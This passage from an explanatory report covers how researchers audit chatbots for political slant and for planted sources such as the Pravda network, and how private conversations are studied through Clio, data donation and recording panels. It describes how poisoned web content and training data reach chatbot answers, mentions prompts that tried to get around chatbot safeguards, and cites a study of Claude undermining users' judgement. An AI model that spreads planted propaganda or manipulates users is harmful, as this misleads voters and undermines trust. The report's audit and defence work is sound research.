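The number of independent investigators has also fallen. The US State Department's Global Engagement Center, which worked against foreign propaganda, no longer exists. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, argues that X's takedown of a Chinese bot network shows the value of the research infrastructure that the US dismantled. DiResta has a personal interest in the argument because she helped run one of the projects that critics attacked as censorship. Still, with fewer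 outside investigators, the record depends more on what companies choose to look for and publish.

The operators' own documents are better evidence of what they wanted, because they were not written for investigators. The work reports in the June case were about building audiences on social media. The Russian reports from Latin America described forgeries, school events and a think-tank. If private chatbots had been important to either operation, the operators would have had good reason to tell their superiors.

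Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, seemed to have turned to generative AI for its influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Leaked GoLaxy documents describe a system that builds psychological profiles and generates false personas, Lawfare reports. This is more personal than a mass campaign, but it still relies on fake people approaching a target, not on a slanted assistant. The documents show what GoLaxy designed, which may differ from what it used.

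OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance and investment scams, which typically depend on private messages. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. Providers can therefore catch people who use an assistant to manipulate others in private, at least with help from the company that carries the messages.

If political operators were doing the same on a large scale through ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had a reasonable chance of finding some of them. The operators it exposed in 2026 sometimes wrote to individuals, but mainly to people who could give them a public audience. The Iranians pitched articles to editors, and one of the Chinese groups wrote messages to a YouTuber.

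Operators also have reasons to prefer a public audience. Jackson and Hendrix report that Russian operations now try to change what people talk about, and rarely what they believe. A story that many people see at once suits that aim better than thousands of separate conversations. Operators can also show their superiors the views, articles and official denials that public posts generate, but they would have no such evidence from a private conversation on someone else's chatbot.

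Some operators may already be using public web pages to influence chatbots. Researchers suspect the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, of doing this. Chatbots can also repeat a new falsehood by accident, as they did with the video about the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico.

Foreign operators who use a company's assistant to write posts or messages therefore probably do focus on public audiences, rather than only appearing to because of where investigators looked. The evidence is much weaker for operators who build chatbots on downloaded models, since no provider can search their conversations. It is weakest for AI companies that might slant their own assistants. A company would not need to reach an audience on social media or report to a funder, and the Grok case became public because of a mistake that a more careful insider would avoid.

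## Audits of chatbot answers and the problem of planted sources

People noticed the change to Grok because its odd replies were public. To look for a slant in private answers, outsiders can audit a chatbot by asking it prepared questions and scoring its answers. They don't need the company's help or access to anyone's conversations. But published failure rates for political questions range from 5% to 90%, largely because auditors choose different questions and score the answers differently.

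### How an audit works

Before the 2026 midterms, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six chatbots on voting rules in ten US states. For each state, they wrote 15 questions a voter might ask, such as whether voting by mail is allowed, and five leading questions based on false or misleading claims, for example about voting machines. They put each question to every chatbot in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers.

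The ISD team first compiled a full answer to each ordinary question from official sources, to use as a standard for scoring. Analysts then classed each chatbot answer as complete, incomplete, outdated or wrong. "Incomplete" meant that the core was right but a voter who followed the answer could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. Political slant is harder to score than accuracy about voting rules, because fair-minded people may disagree about whether a summary of a candidate's record is balanced.

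Auditors also need to ask each question more than once, because a chatbot's answers can vary. The Global Disinformation Index asked a Mistral model eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026). The model sometimes answered that there was no evidence of this and sometimes stated it as fact. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once, so small differences between their six chatbots may be due to chance.

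The answer can also depend on who seems to be asking. For a 2025 audit of Russian state sources, ISD opened new accounts and connected through countries where the test languages are spoken. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) tested 12 models on more than 12,000 questions almost daily from July to November 2024. Answers about the election changed when the researchers told a model the user's demographic group.

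Frequent testing matters because nobody can find out later what a chatbot would have said last month. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) describe AI Watchman, their system for asking chatbots about hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, AI Watchman recorded GPT-5 refusing to answer questions about abortion more often, then returning to its normal rate a week later. Metaxa and Engler accept that this pattern cannot prove OpenAI changed a policy.

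Comparing repeated audits can be misleading if chatbots start to answer more questions. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). Among the questions they did answer, the rate of false claims rose from 26% (18 out of every 69) to 35%. The share of all questions on which they correctly rebutted the false claim also rose, from about 51% to 65%.

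### How many questions an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant's answers have become more slanted since the last election. If the share of slanted answers has risen from 5% to 10%, how many questions would it take to detect the change? The calculation resembles the one for deactivation experiments, with the same 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for an 80% chance of success. With p₁ as the old share and p₂ as the new one, the number of questions in each period is:

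n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430

The 430 questions must be independent, and asking 43 questions ten times each is not a substitute. If a chatbot gets a question wrong once, it will probably get it wrong again. With m repeats of each question and a correlation of r between the answers to the same question, the answers are worth only:

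number of answers ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

With ten repeats of each question and a correlation of 0.8 between repeats, the 430 answers provide about as much information as 52 independent ones. Repeating a question shows how much a chatbot's answers vary, but it adds little information about other questions.

An auditor can save effort by asking the same questions in both periods and counting the answers that changed. About 150 questions would be enough if every changed answer became more slanted, but the auditor would need more if some became less slanted.

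Scoring errors increase the number of questions needed. If the scorer wrongly marks 5% of fair answers as slanted, the apparent rise is from 9.75% to 14.5%, and detecting it takes about 740 questions in each period. These figures are for one chatbot in one language, so comparing four chatbots in three languages would take 12 such sets of questions.

Frequent monitoring also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, a system that tested 200 topics each week would flag about ten changes a week even if nothing had changed. An auditor who finds a sudden shift should test it again with new questions before accusing anyone.

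### How planted sources reach an answer

A planted source can influence a chatbot through its training data or through live search. Many companies train models on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that this archive contains material from the Pravda network and from the Russian state broadcaster RT. In some cases, the researchers could get a major downloadable model to reproduce such material almost word for word. This shows that the model memorized the text, but not that the text changes its answers to ordinary questions, since its training data usually also includes reporting that contradicts the text.

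Planted material can reach users faster through live search than through training data, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a page published that morning. The company can block the page once it knows about it, whereas DFRLab argues that removing material from a trained model requires expensive retraining. Some developers filter the data before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model for European languages, describes removing the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions.

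Both routes are most dangerous where there is little reliable coverage. A chatbot that looks up a major event finds many good reports, but one that looks up an invented event in a small village may find only the fabricated ones, because journalists rarely debunk a rumour until it has spread.

Fact-checks seem to help chatbots reject false claims. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of the others (reported in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Fact-checkers may choose claims that are easier to disprove, which could explain part of the gap. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact saw some chatbots correct their errors within days, often citing its articles, while others kept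 repeating theirs.

Blocking known sites may do little to keep their claims out of a chatbot's answers. In a small test, GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim hardly changed, probably because other sites carried the same claims.

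### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to plant sources on a large scale. It consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Its main English-language site had only about 955 visitors a month, so NewsGuard and others concluded that the articles were meant for machines to process.

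NewsGuard found that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a rate of 5%.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each worded three ways | 13 questions, each put to every chatbot eight times |
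| Wording | Neutral, leading, or meant to produce misinformation | Neutral, asking for a yes or no |
| What counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | Confirming the claim |
| Total answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that failed | 33% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two audits found nearly the same rate of chatbots linking to the network, but different rates of chatbots endorsing false claims. The audits' wording and scoring probably explain much of that difference.

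A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a malicious user who wanted the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. These prompts test whether a propagandist can use a chatbot as a writing tool, but reveal little about what an ordinary person would read. NewsGuard did not report the results for each wording separately, but its ordinary questions also produced failures. Four of the ten chatbots said that fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, a story based on a staged video.

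Timing may also have affected the results. Alyukov and colleagues questioned the chatbots on 22 April 2025, about a month after NewsGuard's report, and took five of their 13 questions from it. By then, a chatbot that searched the web could find NewsGuard's own rebuttals. In a later informal test described by UTS (2025), ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed the Azov story and linked to fact-checkers.

The 5% figure is also less precise than one would expect from 416 answers. All 34 links to Pravda sites came from five combinations of chatbot and question. Copilot, for instance, linked to the network all eight times the researchers asked whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Armenia. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported a false claim. A slightly different choice of questions or chatbots could have changed the result considerably.

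Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, not to deliberate grooming. The links appeared only in answers about narrow claims that few reliable outlets had discussed, and not in answers about well-covered subjects, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, the links would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

This shows where chatbots are vulnerable, but it doesn't rule out grooming. A planted page is most likely to reach an answer when few other pages cover the subject, so a deliberate campaign would leave much the same pattern. The researchers reply that Pravda copies everything instead of concentrating on obscure subjects. But a network that publishes millions of articles will cover many obscure subjects without targeting them.

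As separate evidence of intent, NewsGuard cites John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows ambition but doesn't show that the effort worked, and Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigners often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

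### Tests of Russian claims in 2026

Newer audits mostly support the lower estimates for ordinary questions and the higher ones for obscure subjects. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a joint test with NewsGuard in July, which asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. According to Abu-Fadel, they did not challenge the narrative at all in 12 of 180 answers.

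The remaining answers, nearly a fifth of the total, were muddled. Meta AI, for example, treated an invented story about Ukrainian soldiers in France as a magazine report, then said in the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. Auditors could therefore report a failure rate of 7% or 25% from the same test, depending on whether they count muddled answers as failures.

NPR also tested four search engines, counting a search as a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Searches failed 18 times out of 120, or 15%, which was worse than the chatbots, but one of the engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the average. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both chatbots and ordinary links, and people see those summaries without choosing to ask a chatbot.

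For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) built an automated system to audit chatbots on a much larger scale. They found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, especially when answering general questions about Ukraine. When chatbots did present the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the difference from earlier findings mainly to the earlier audits' small scale. But a small sample makes an estimate imprecise, not necessarily too high, so the choice of questions probably matters more.

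GDI deliberately asked about subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude repeated the false or contested claim in 70% of answers and Mistral in 71%. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20% for Mistral. Claude presented the claim as true about 20% of the time, and Mistral 34%.

The think tank Demos got a result between these extremes when it asked five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. Of 3,000 answers, about one in six supported or amplified the claims and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026).

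Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants around Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states owned or influenced appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. Assistants can cite a source without endorsing it, and part of the gap may exist because more of the Russian-language web comes from Russia. The rate did not rise before the election, which suggests that the difference comes from how assistants choose sources rather than from a campaign timed for the vote.

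The language a developer trains a model for does not determine how well the model resists disinformation. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four related downloadable models in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The model adapted for Ukrainian resisted Russian disinformation least when questioned in Russian, while the one adapted for Russian rejected it most strongly, a difference that an audit in English alone would have missed.

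### The fake video about James Talarico

A new falsehood creates a data void even around a prominent person. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of sexual abuse. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had spread a similar accusation against Tim Walz in 2024.

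The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview repeated the false claim when NewsGuard questioned them almost 24 hours later. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter, so its answer looked better supported than it was to anyone who did not check the links. Google and Microsoft had announced safeguards for the midterms a month earlier.

The case shows a weakness of scheduled audits. The ISD team collected its answers in June, and even a weekly test could have missed an error that lasted a day or two. To catch such an error, someone has to know about the new falsehood and question the chatbots within hours.

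### Open and hidden attempts to shape answers

Some attempts to influence a chatbot's answers involve no deception. De la Fuente and colleagues urge election officials to remove outdated pages and make current ones easy for AI systems to read. Businesses already adapt their websites so that chatbots will mention them, a practice called generative engine optimisation, and *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) studies how it could affect candidates' visibility. A candidate who publishes a clear policy page under their own name is campaigning, but paying a supposedly independent website to praise the policy would fit the definition of an influence operation.

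A government that controls what its newspapers print also controls much of what a model can learn in that language, so it can shape chatbots' answers without intending to. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom.

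An ordinary chatbot error is easy to mistake for the effect of a planted source. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) reports a test run after fake videos circulated of rock stars criticising Armenia's prime minister. Fact-checkers asked four chatbots whether internationally famous artists had criticised him, and 11 of the 24 answers were yes. But Claude's answer named Serj Tankian of System of a Down, who was not in the fake videos the article describes, and the fact-checkers found no such criticism by him. The fakes may have influenced that answer, or it may have been a plausible guess.

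### Election answers and voting advice

Most voters who consult a chatbot will ask about more ordinary things than Russian propaganda. In the ISD audit, 71% of English answers to voters' questions were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete and 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 had the highest share of complete answers, at 89%, and Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest, at 61%. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

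Spanish speakers got worse answers. Only 55% were complete, mostly because the chatbots left out details a voter would need. When asked whether a voter could vote by mail, the chatbots gave complete answers 35 percentage points less often in Spanish than in English.

Many errors had mundane causes. Arizona had shortened the time voters have to fix a mismatched signature on a postal ballot from five business days to five calendar days, but five of the six chatbots gave the old deadline in at least one language. A voter who relied on that answer could miss the deadline and lose their vote, even if no one had planted a false source.

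The chatbots did much better with the leading questions. They refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and affirmed it in about 1%. Government sites and civic nonprofits supplied about 85% of the citations for ordinary questions, and the researchers saw no sign that anyone had successfully manipulated the choice of sources. However, most of the false claims were well known, and the chatbots were less reliable on subjects that fact-checkers had covered less.

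Forum AI found that four chatbots' answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so more than half of all the answers seem to have failed only on bias or sourcing, which depend more on the auditor's judgement. The 90% figure is also higher than it would be for a single test, because each answer had to pass all three.

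Voting advice requires a different kind of audit because there is no correct candidate. European voters have long used websites such as Germany's *Wahl-O-Mat*, which compare a person's opinions with the parties' positions. An auditor can similarly invent voters whose opinions match a particular party and check whether the chatbot recommends it. If ten parties have equal numbers of matching voters, each should get about a tenth of the recommendations. The audit can reveal a slant without anyone having to judge whether the chatbot's wording is balanced.

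The Dutch data protection authority used this approach before the parliamentary election of October 2025. It found that chatbots recommended the same two parties far too often, whatever the invented voter's opinions, and it warned people not to rely on them for voting advice. The result shows bias, but not whether anyone intended it. A chatbot might favour parties that appear often in its training data, and a company that secretly promoted those parties could produce the same result.

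Chatbots may also misdescribe political parties when they have poor information. *Polistemics* (2026) tests this by controlling what information a model receives before it answers a question about a party's position. Researchers can therefore study the effect of bad sources without publishing any on the web.

### What audits miss

Most auditors use a new account or none, so they don't see how assistants answer real users with histories. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other assistants can remember a person's job, location, preferences and earlier conversations. An assistant might describe a tax proposal differently to someone who has complained about taxes for months. Auditors can invent histories for test accounts, but they cannot reproduce the variety of real ones. A company that wanted to hide a slant could also show it only to established accounts.

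The version of a chatbot that auditors test may differ from the one the public uses. De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of their six chatbots through companies' interfaces for software developers, which may not use the same system prompt or election safeguards as the consumer apps. Such an audit could miss a change like the one to Grok's system prompt.

Audits can also miss what happens in long conversations. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a Los Angeles voter who got a recommendation for mayor only after she sharpened her question and asked for strategic options. An audit that stopped after the first answer would have missed that recommendation. De la Fuente and colleagues call their results on false claims a best case, because a user who keeps pressing a point may eventually get the chatbot to agree.

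Even a perfect audit would not show how many people receive a bad answer. Google objected to NPR's test, saying that people rarely ask such questions. Alyukov and colleagues similarly argue that a Pravda site is likely to appear only when a user asks something very specific about a poorly covered subject. Even the midterms rarely came up in the experiment by Velez and colleagues.

The reach of a chatbot's errors depends on how often people ask the affected questions, as well as how often the answers are wrong. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with an assistant. One in 100,000 concerns an obscure false claim, and the assistant repeats the claim in 70% of those, or 700 conversations. Another 0.5% concern an election, and the assistant gives slanted answers in 5% of those, or 25,000 conversations. The first failure rate is much higher, but the second problem affects more than 30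 times as many conversations. Auditors can estimate the failure rates from outside, but they need the providers' records to learn how often people ask each kind of question.

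## Studying private conversations without exposing them

AI companies hold the records of private conversations that auditors lack. In privacy-preserving analysis, software sorts and counts these conversations and releases only group totals and summaries, so nobody has to read them. Researchers who don't want to depend on a company can ask users to donate their chat histories, or recruit a panel of people whose browsers or phones record what chatbots tell them.

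### How Anthropic's software sorts conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the best-documented system of this kind, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. A researcher first writes questions, such as what the user wants done or whether the assistant disagrees with the user. Claude answers these questions for every conversation in a sample, leaving out private details. The software counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. For an open question, it converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers. It drops any group with too few conversations or too few users. Claude writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, and a final automated check removes groups whose summaries still contain private information.

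A researcher could, for example, ask which candidate, if any, each answer favoured. They might learn that 3% of answers favoured one candidate, 1% the other and the rest neither, without ever seeing an answer. Sorting 100,000 conversations this way cost only about $49 in 2024.

To test the software, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. The software put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. But the 2024 tests did not cover judgements about how an assistant behaved, which are harder than sorting by topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) tells researchers not to cite the accuracy figures for such judgements, including those about political slant.

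Anthropic also describes several known errors. If a question demands a judgement about every conversation, Claude will supply one even without evidence. In an example Anthropic invented, Claude concludes that a user dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. A researcher who asked which way each answer leaned, without offering "neither" as an option, could therefore find a slant in almost every answer. Claude also tends to describe problems too harshly, so it may label a correct answer given without hedging "overconfidence". Two runs on the same conversations also produce different groups, so a small change in a group's size from one month to the next may not reflect a real change in the conversations.

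A study of slant would have another problem, because Claude would be judging its own answers. If training had given Claude a political lean, the answers it rated as balanced might lean the same way. Researchers could check for this by having supporters of different parties score a set of test answers and comparing Claude's scores with theirs.

The minimum group size can hide rare conversations. Suppose the software drops groups of fewer than 50 conversations. In a sample of 250,000, it would drop any kind of conversation rarer than one in 5,000. A sample of that size from September would have contained roughly 25 requests for voting advice, so they would be dropped. Researchers can avoid this by filtering conversations by topic before grouping them. Before the 2024 election, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about US politics and then grouped only those. If all 250,000 conversations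 concerned elections, about 5,000 of them would be requests for voting advice. Even then, the privacy rules might remove some groups about named public figures, which could include candidates.

Anthropic has already used its records to study a form of influence. *Disempowerment patterns* looks for conversations in which Claude may undermine people's judgement, and reports that they are becoming more common. People tended to rate these conversations favourably at the time, but poorly when they seemed to have acted on Claude's answers. A company that relied on users' immediate ratings to detect manipulation could therefore miss it.

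### Outside researchers' questions about Claude

Until 2026, outsiders could analyse the totals that Anthropic published but could not choose what it counted. That spring, the company let three research groups use its records to investigate their own questions. Anthropic (2026) believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data. The groups were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

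| Team | Subject | Early findings | Share of conversations in groups that Anthropic edited or withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How people work with Claude | In over half of conversations, people handed over tasks that affected others or were hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, they set the direction and Claude assisted. | 4.3% |
| Oxford | How people feel while using Claude | People were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. | 3.9% |
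| METR | How much time Claude saves programmers | Newer models seemed to save more time than older ones. | 3.0% |

None of the teams studied politics, but the Stanford results are relevant to influence because they suggest that people consult Claude on important decisions, especially when they want legal or financial guidance. People usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone can rewrite a paragraph without checking its facts. The Oxford results cannot show whether a warm assistant cheers people up or cheerful people get warmer replies.

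Anthropic could review the teams' work only for accuracy, user privacy, its own confidential information, and information that would help people break its rules. The agreements allowed the teams to publish findings inconvenient for the company. Anthropic told them which groups it had altered or removed and why. It mostly withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. It also released the totals the teams received, so other researchers can reanalyse them.

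Anthropic still controlled much of the process. It chose groups it already knew, paid for the analysis, helped to rephrase the questions and had the final say over what data to share. It also removed all results from one Oxford question because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading groupings. The removal may well have been right, but no outsider could read the conversations to check. In a study of slanted answers, the right to protect confidential information could be a bigger obstacle, because a company might argue that its hidden instructions are confidential.

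METR's study used a sample from the weeks before and after the release of a new Claude model, so METR could compare the two periods. Researchers could detect slant in the same way, by comparing election answers from before and after a change to the system prompt. They would need to know the date of the change or sample often enough to notice a sudden change in the answers.

The pilot left out business customers, including those that build their own products on Claude. A persuasive chatbot that an outside group built on Claude would not have appeared in the results. Each study also drew a new random sample, so researchers could not follow a person's conversations over several months. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run and has not decided how far to expand it.

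### What other companies offer

OpenAI publishes regular totals for ChatGPT. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It sorts them by broad topic, region and age, and by whether people were asking for information, requesting work or expressing themselves. These categories could show that people in one age group ask more questions, but not what ChatGPT told them about a candidate.

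Outside economists can apply for closer access. In June, OpenAI (2026) offered selected researchers $25,000, a monthly allowance for an assistant and access to approved usage data under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers control their study design and analysis but must share interim findings with OpenAI and publish through its review process. OpenAI will not share conversations under any circumstances. Its suggested subjects include jobs, education and public services, but not persuasion or elections.

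Google's main public study also concerns the economy. *Understanding the AI economy* introduces ATLAS, a collection of totals from 15 million interactions with the Gemini app, the AI Mode in Google's search engine and the interface that software developers use. Google matches the interactions to occupations and work tasks, which is useful for studying who uses AI to write contracts but much less useful for studying what AI tells voters.

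If Anthropic's pilot was the first of its kind, as the company says, then neither Meta nor any companion company had given outsiders similar access by August 2026. This lack of access matters most for companion apps, because outsiders have few other ways to study users' long relationships with them. One alternative, Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users, lost most of its participants within a year.

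### Donated chat histories

Data donation gives researchers the actual conversations. Users of ChatGPT and Claude can download their histories from the settings menu and pass them on. The files contain the questions, the answers and the dates, but normally not the company's hidden instructions. Researchers can let donors remove conversations before donating, or give them software that strips out names before the file leaves their computer.

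Zhao and colleagues used a version of this method when participants in their AI deactivation study shared ChatGPT conversations. Before joining Anthropic's pilot, METR tried it on a month of coding sessions from seven of its own staff, in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). Seven people at one research organisation cannot represent programmers in general, let alone voters. But METR had the full transcripts, so it could in principle check any surprising result against them. It could not do this with the 250,000 conversations in the pilot.

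WildChat, the best-known public collection, contains conversations from people who agreed to have them recorded and published in exchange for free use of OpenAI's models through the researchers' website. Tamkin and colleagues found many requests in it for help writing prompts for image generators. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection, contained more conversations in which people tested what a model could or would do. Volunteers in both collections had different habits from ordinary Claude users.

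This difference caused problems in Anthropic's pilot. The teams first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check Claude's judgements against the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading groups with real Claude conversations. A measure of political persuasion tested only on WildChat could fail in the same way.

WildChat also cannot reveal a slant in ChatGPT's system prompt, because its users talked to OpenAI's models through the collectors' website, which did not use the instructions in OpenAI's own app. Someone studying WildChat could learn how people bring up politics and how the underlying model replies, but would miss any change that OpenAI made only to its consumer product. Histories that people download from their own ChatGPT accounts would include replies affected by such a change.

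Donors are unlikely to be typical users, however. People who have had embarrassing or painful conversations with a chatbot have the most reason to refuse to donate, or to delete those conversations first. Those may also be the conversations in which they rely on the chatbot most. People who distrust universities may also decline, and if they mostly support one party, the donated conversations will overrepresent the other party's supporters.

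### Panels that record what people see

In a recording panel, participants install software that captures their chatbot use as it happens. Researchers have long done something similar with social media, as Eady and colleagues did with Twitter timelines. For chatbots, they could start with the browser extension from the AI deactivation study, which already checked participants' lists of recent ChatGPT conversations.

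Recording captures what a donated chat history leaves out. A panel could show that someone saw a rumour on X, asked Gemini about it, and then opened one of the pages Gemini cited. It could also capture conversations that participants later deleted, and the AI summaries above search results, which do not appear in chat histories.

The main technical difficulty is recording conversations on phones. A browser extension can read a web page but not a separate phone app. Software that captures the whole screen could read the app, but it would also record banking details and messages from friends. Fewer people would accept that, and their friends would not have consented to being recorded. People who know researchers are recording them may also avoid sensitive subjects, at least for the first few weeks.

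Velez and colleagues avoided the phone problem by building their own assistant, so they could study all its conversations and knew its exact instructions. But such an assistant can only show what a company could do, not what ChatGPT or Gemini is doing. Recruitment was also hard, since fewer than one in a thousand of the voters they emailed enrolled.

### What each method could detect

| | Analysis by the provider | Donated histories | Recording panel |
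|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions | The company, or outsiders it accepts | Researchers | Researchers |
| Who or what is missing | Users of other companies' products, and often business customers | People who refuse, and conversations that donors remove | People who refuse, and often conversations in phone apps |
| Signs of a slanted system prompt | A change in the answers, if the company allows the question | A change in the answers, some time later | A change in the answers, within days |
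| Signs of a coordinated campaign | Similar requests from many accounts, and citations of planted sources | Citations of planted sources | Citations of planted sources, and the pages people visited before and after |
| Main cost to privacy | Software sorts the conversations of people who did not volunteer | Researchers hold the full conversations of people who did | Researchers may also record other browsing, and other people's messages |

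Only the assistant's provider can see a campaign from the operator's side. Anthropic found one network of automated accounts because many of them asked Claude for search keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke the company's rules. Anthropic's software groups conversations by meaning, so it can find such a network even when the operators change their wording.

Planted sources would probably be the easiest form of influence to measure. Anthropic's software can count simple features of a conversation without asking Claude to judge anything. A company could learn how often real users receive answers that cite planted sources by counting citations to sites on a public list, such as the Pravda network's domains. The count would miss answers that repeated a false claim from an unlisted site.

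Slant is harder to measure in real conversations because users ask different questions. If supporters of one candidate ask friendlier questions about that candidate, the answers may look slanted even when the assistant treats everyone alike. Researchers with donated conversations could put the same questions to a fresh account, or to another company's assistant, and compare the answers. This would combine real questions with the controlled comparison of an audit.

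It would also take many donors. Detecting a rise in slanted answers from 5% to 10% requires about 430 independent answers in each period. Suppose every donor provides 100 conversations and, as in the earlier example of Claude users, 15% of donors have 3.4 conversations each about the election, an average of 0.51 per donor. Suppose also that answers to the same person have a correlation of 0.2. The number of donors needed in each period is then:

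430 × [1 + (3.4 − 1) × 0.2] ÷ 0.51 ≈ 1,250

A well-funded university team could recruit that many ChatGPT users. Only about 4% of American adults use Claude in a given week, so a Claude study would have to screen more than 30,000 people, even if every user agreed to take part.

A study of this size would miss most narrow campaigns. If a companion character pushed politics on one user in 10,000, a random sample of 1,250 users would have only a 12% chance of including one of them. Donation and panels are therefore much better suited to checking whether a popular assistant treats the public fairly than to finding a few targeted users. The provider, however, could search all its records for the character's remarks.

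### Whether monitoring is itself a danger

Any system that can find political conversations could also help a government find its critics. The features that make monitoring useful against influence operations are also the most dangerous. When Anthropic investigates abuse, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic exposed the automated network this way, and a hostile government could use the same methods to identify people planning a protest.

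Companies already store the conversations, but this only partly supports the usual argument that counting them adds little risk. A huge archive is more dangerous when someone can search it, and AI has made searching cheap. At Anthropic's 2024 cost, a government with access to 100 million conversations could sort them for less than $50,000. But the techniques are widely known, so a government that obtained the conversations would not need Anthropic's software. Deleting old conversations would therefore offer much more protection than stopping companies from publishing totals, which would offer little.

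Published totals also carry risks, though smaller ones. Suppose a company reports that 70% of a group of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29% medium, but withholds the figure for high frustration because the category is too small. Readers can still work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic, which gives this example, does not consider such a deduction harmful unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

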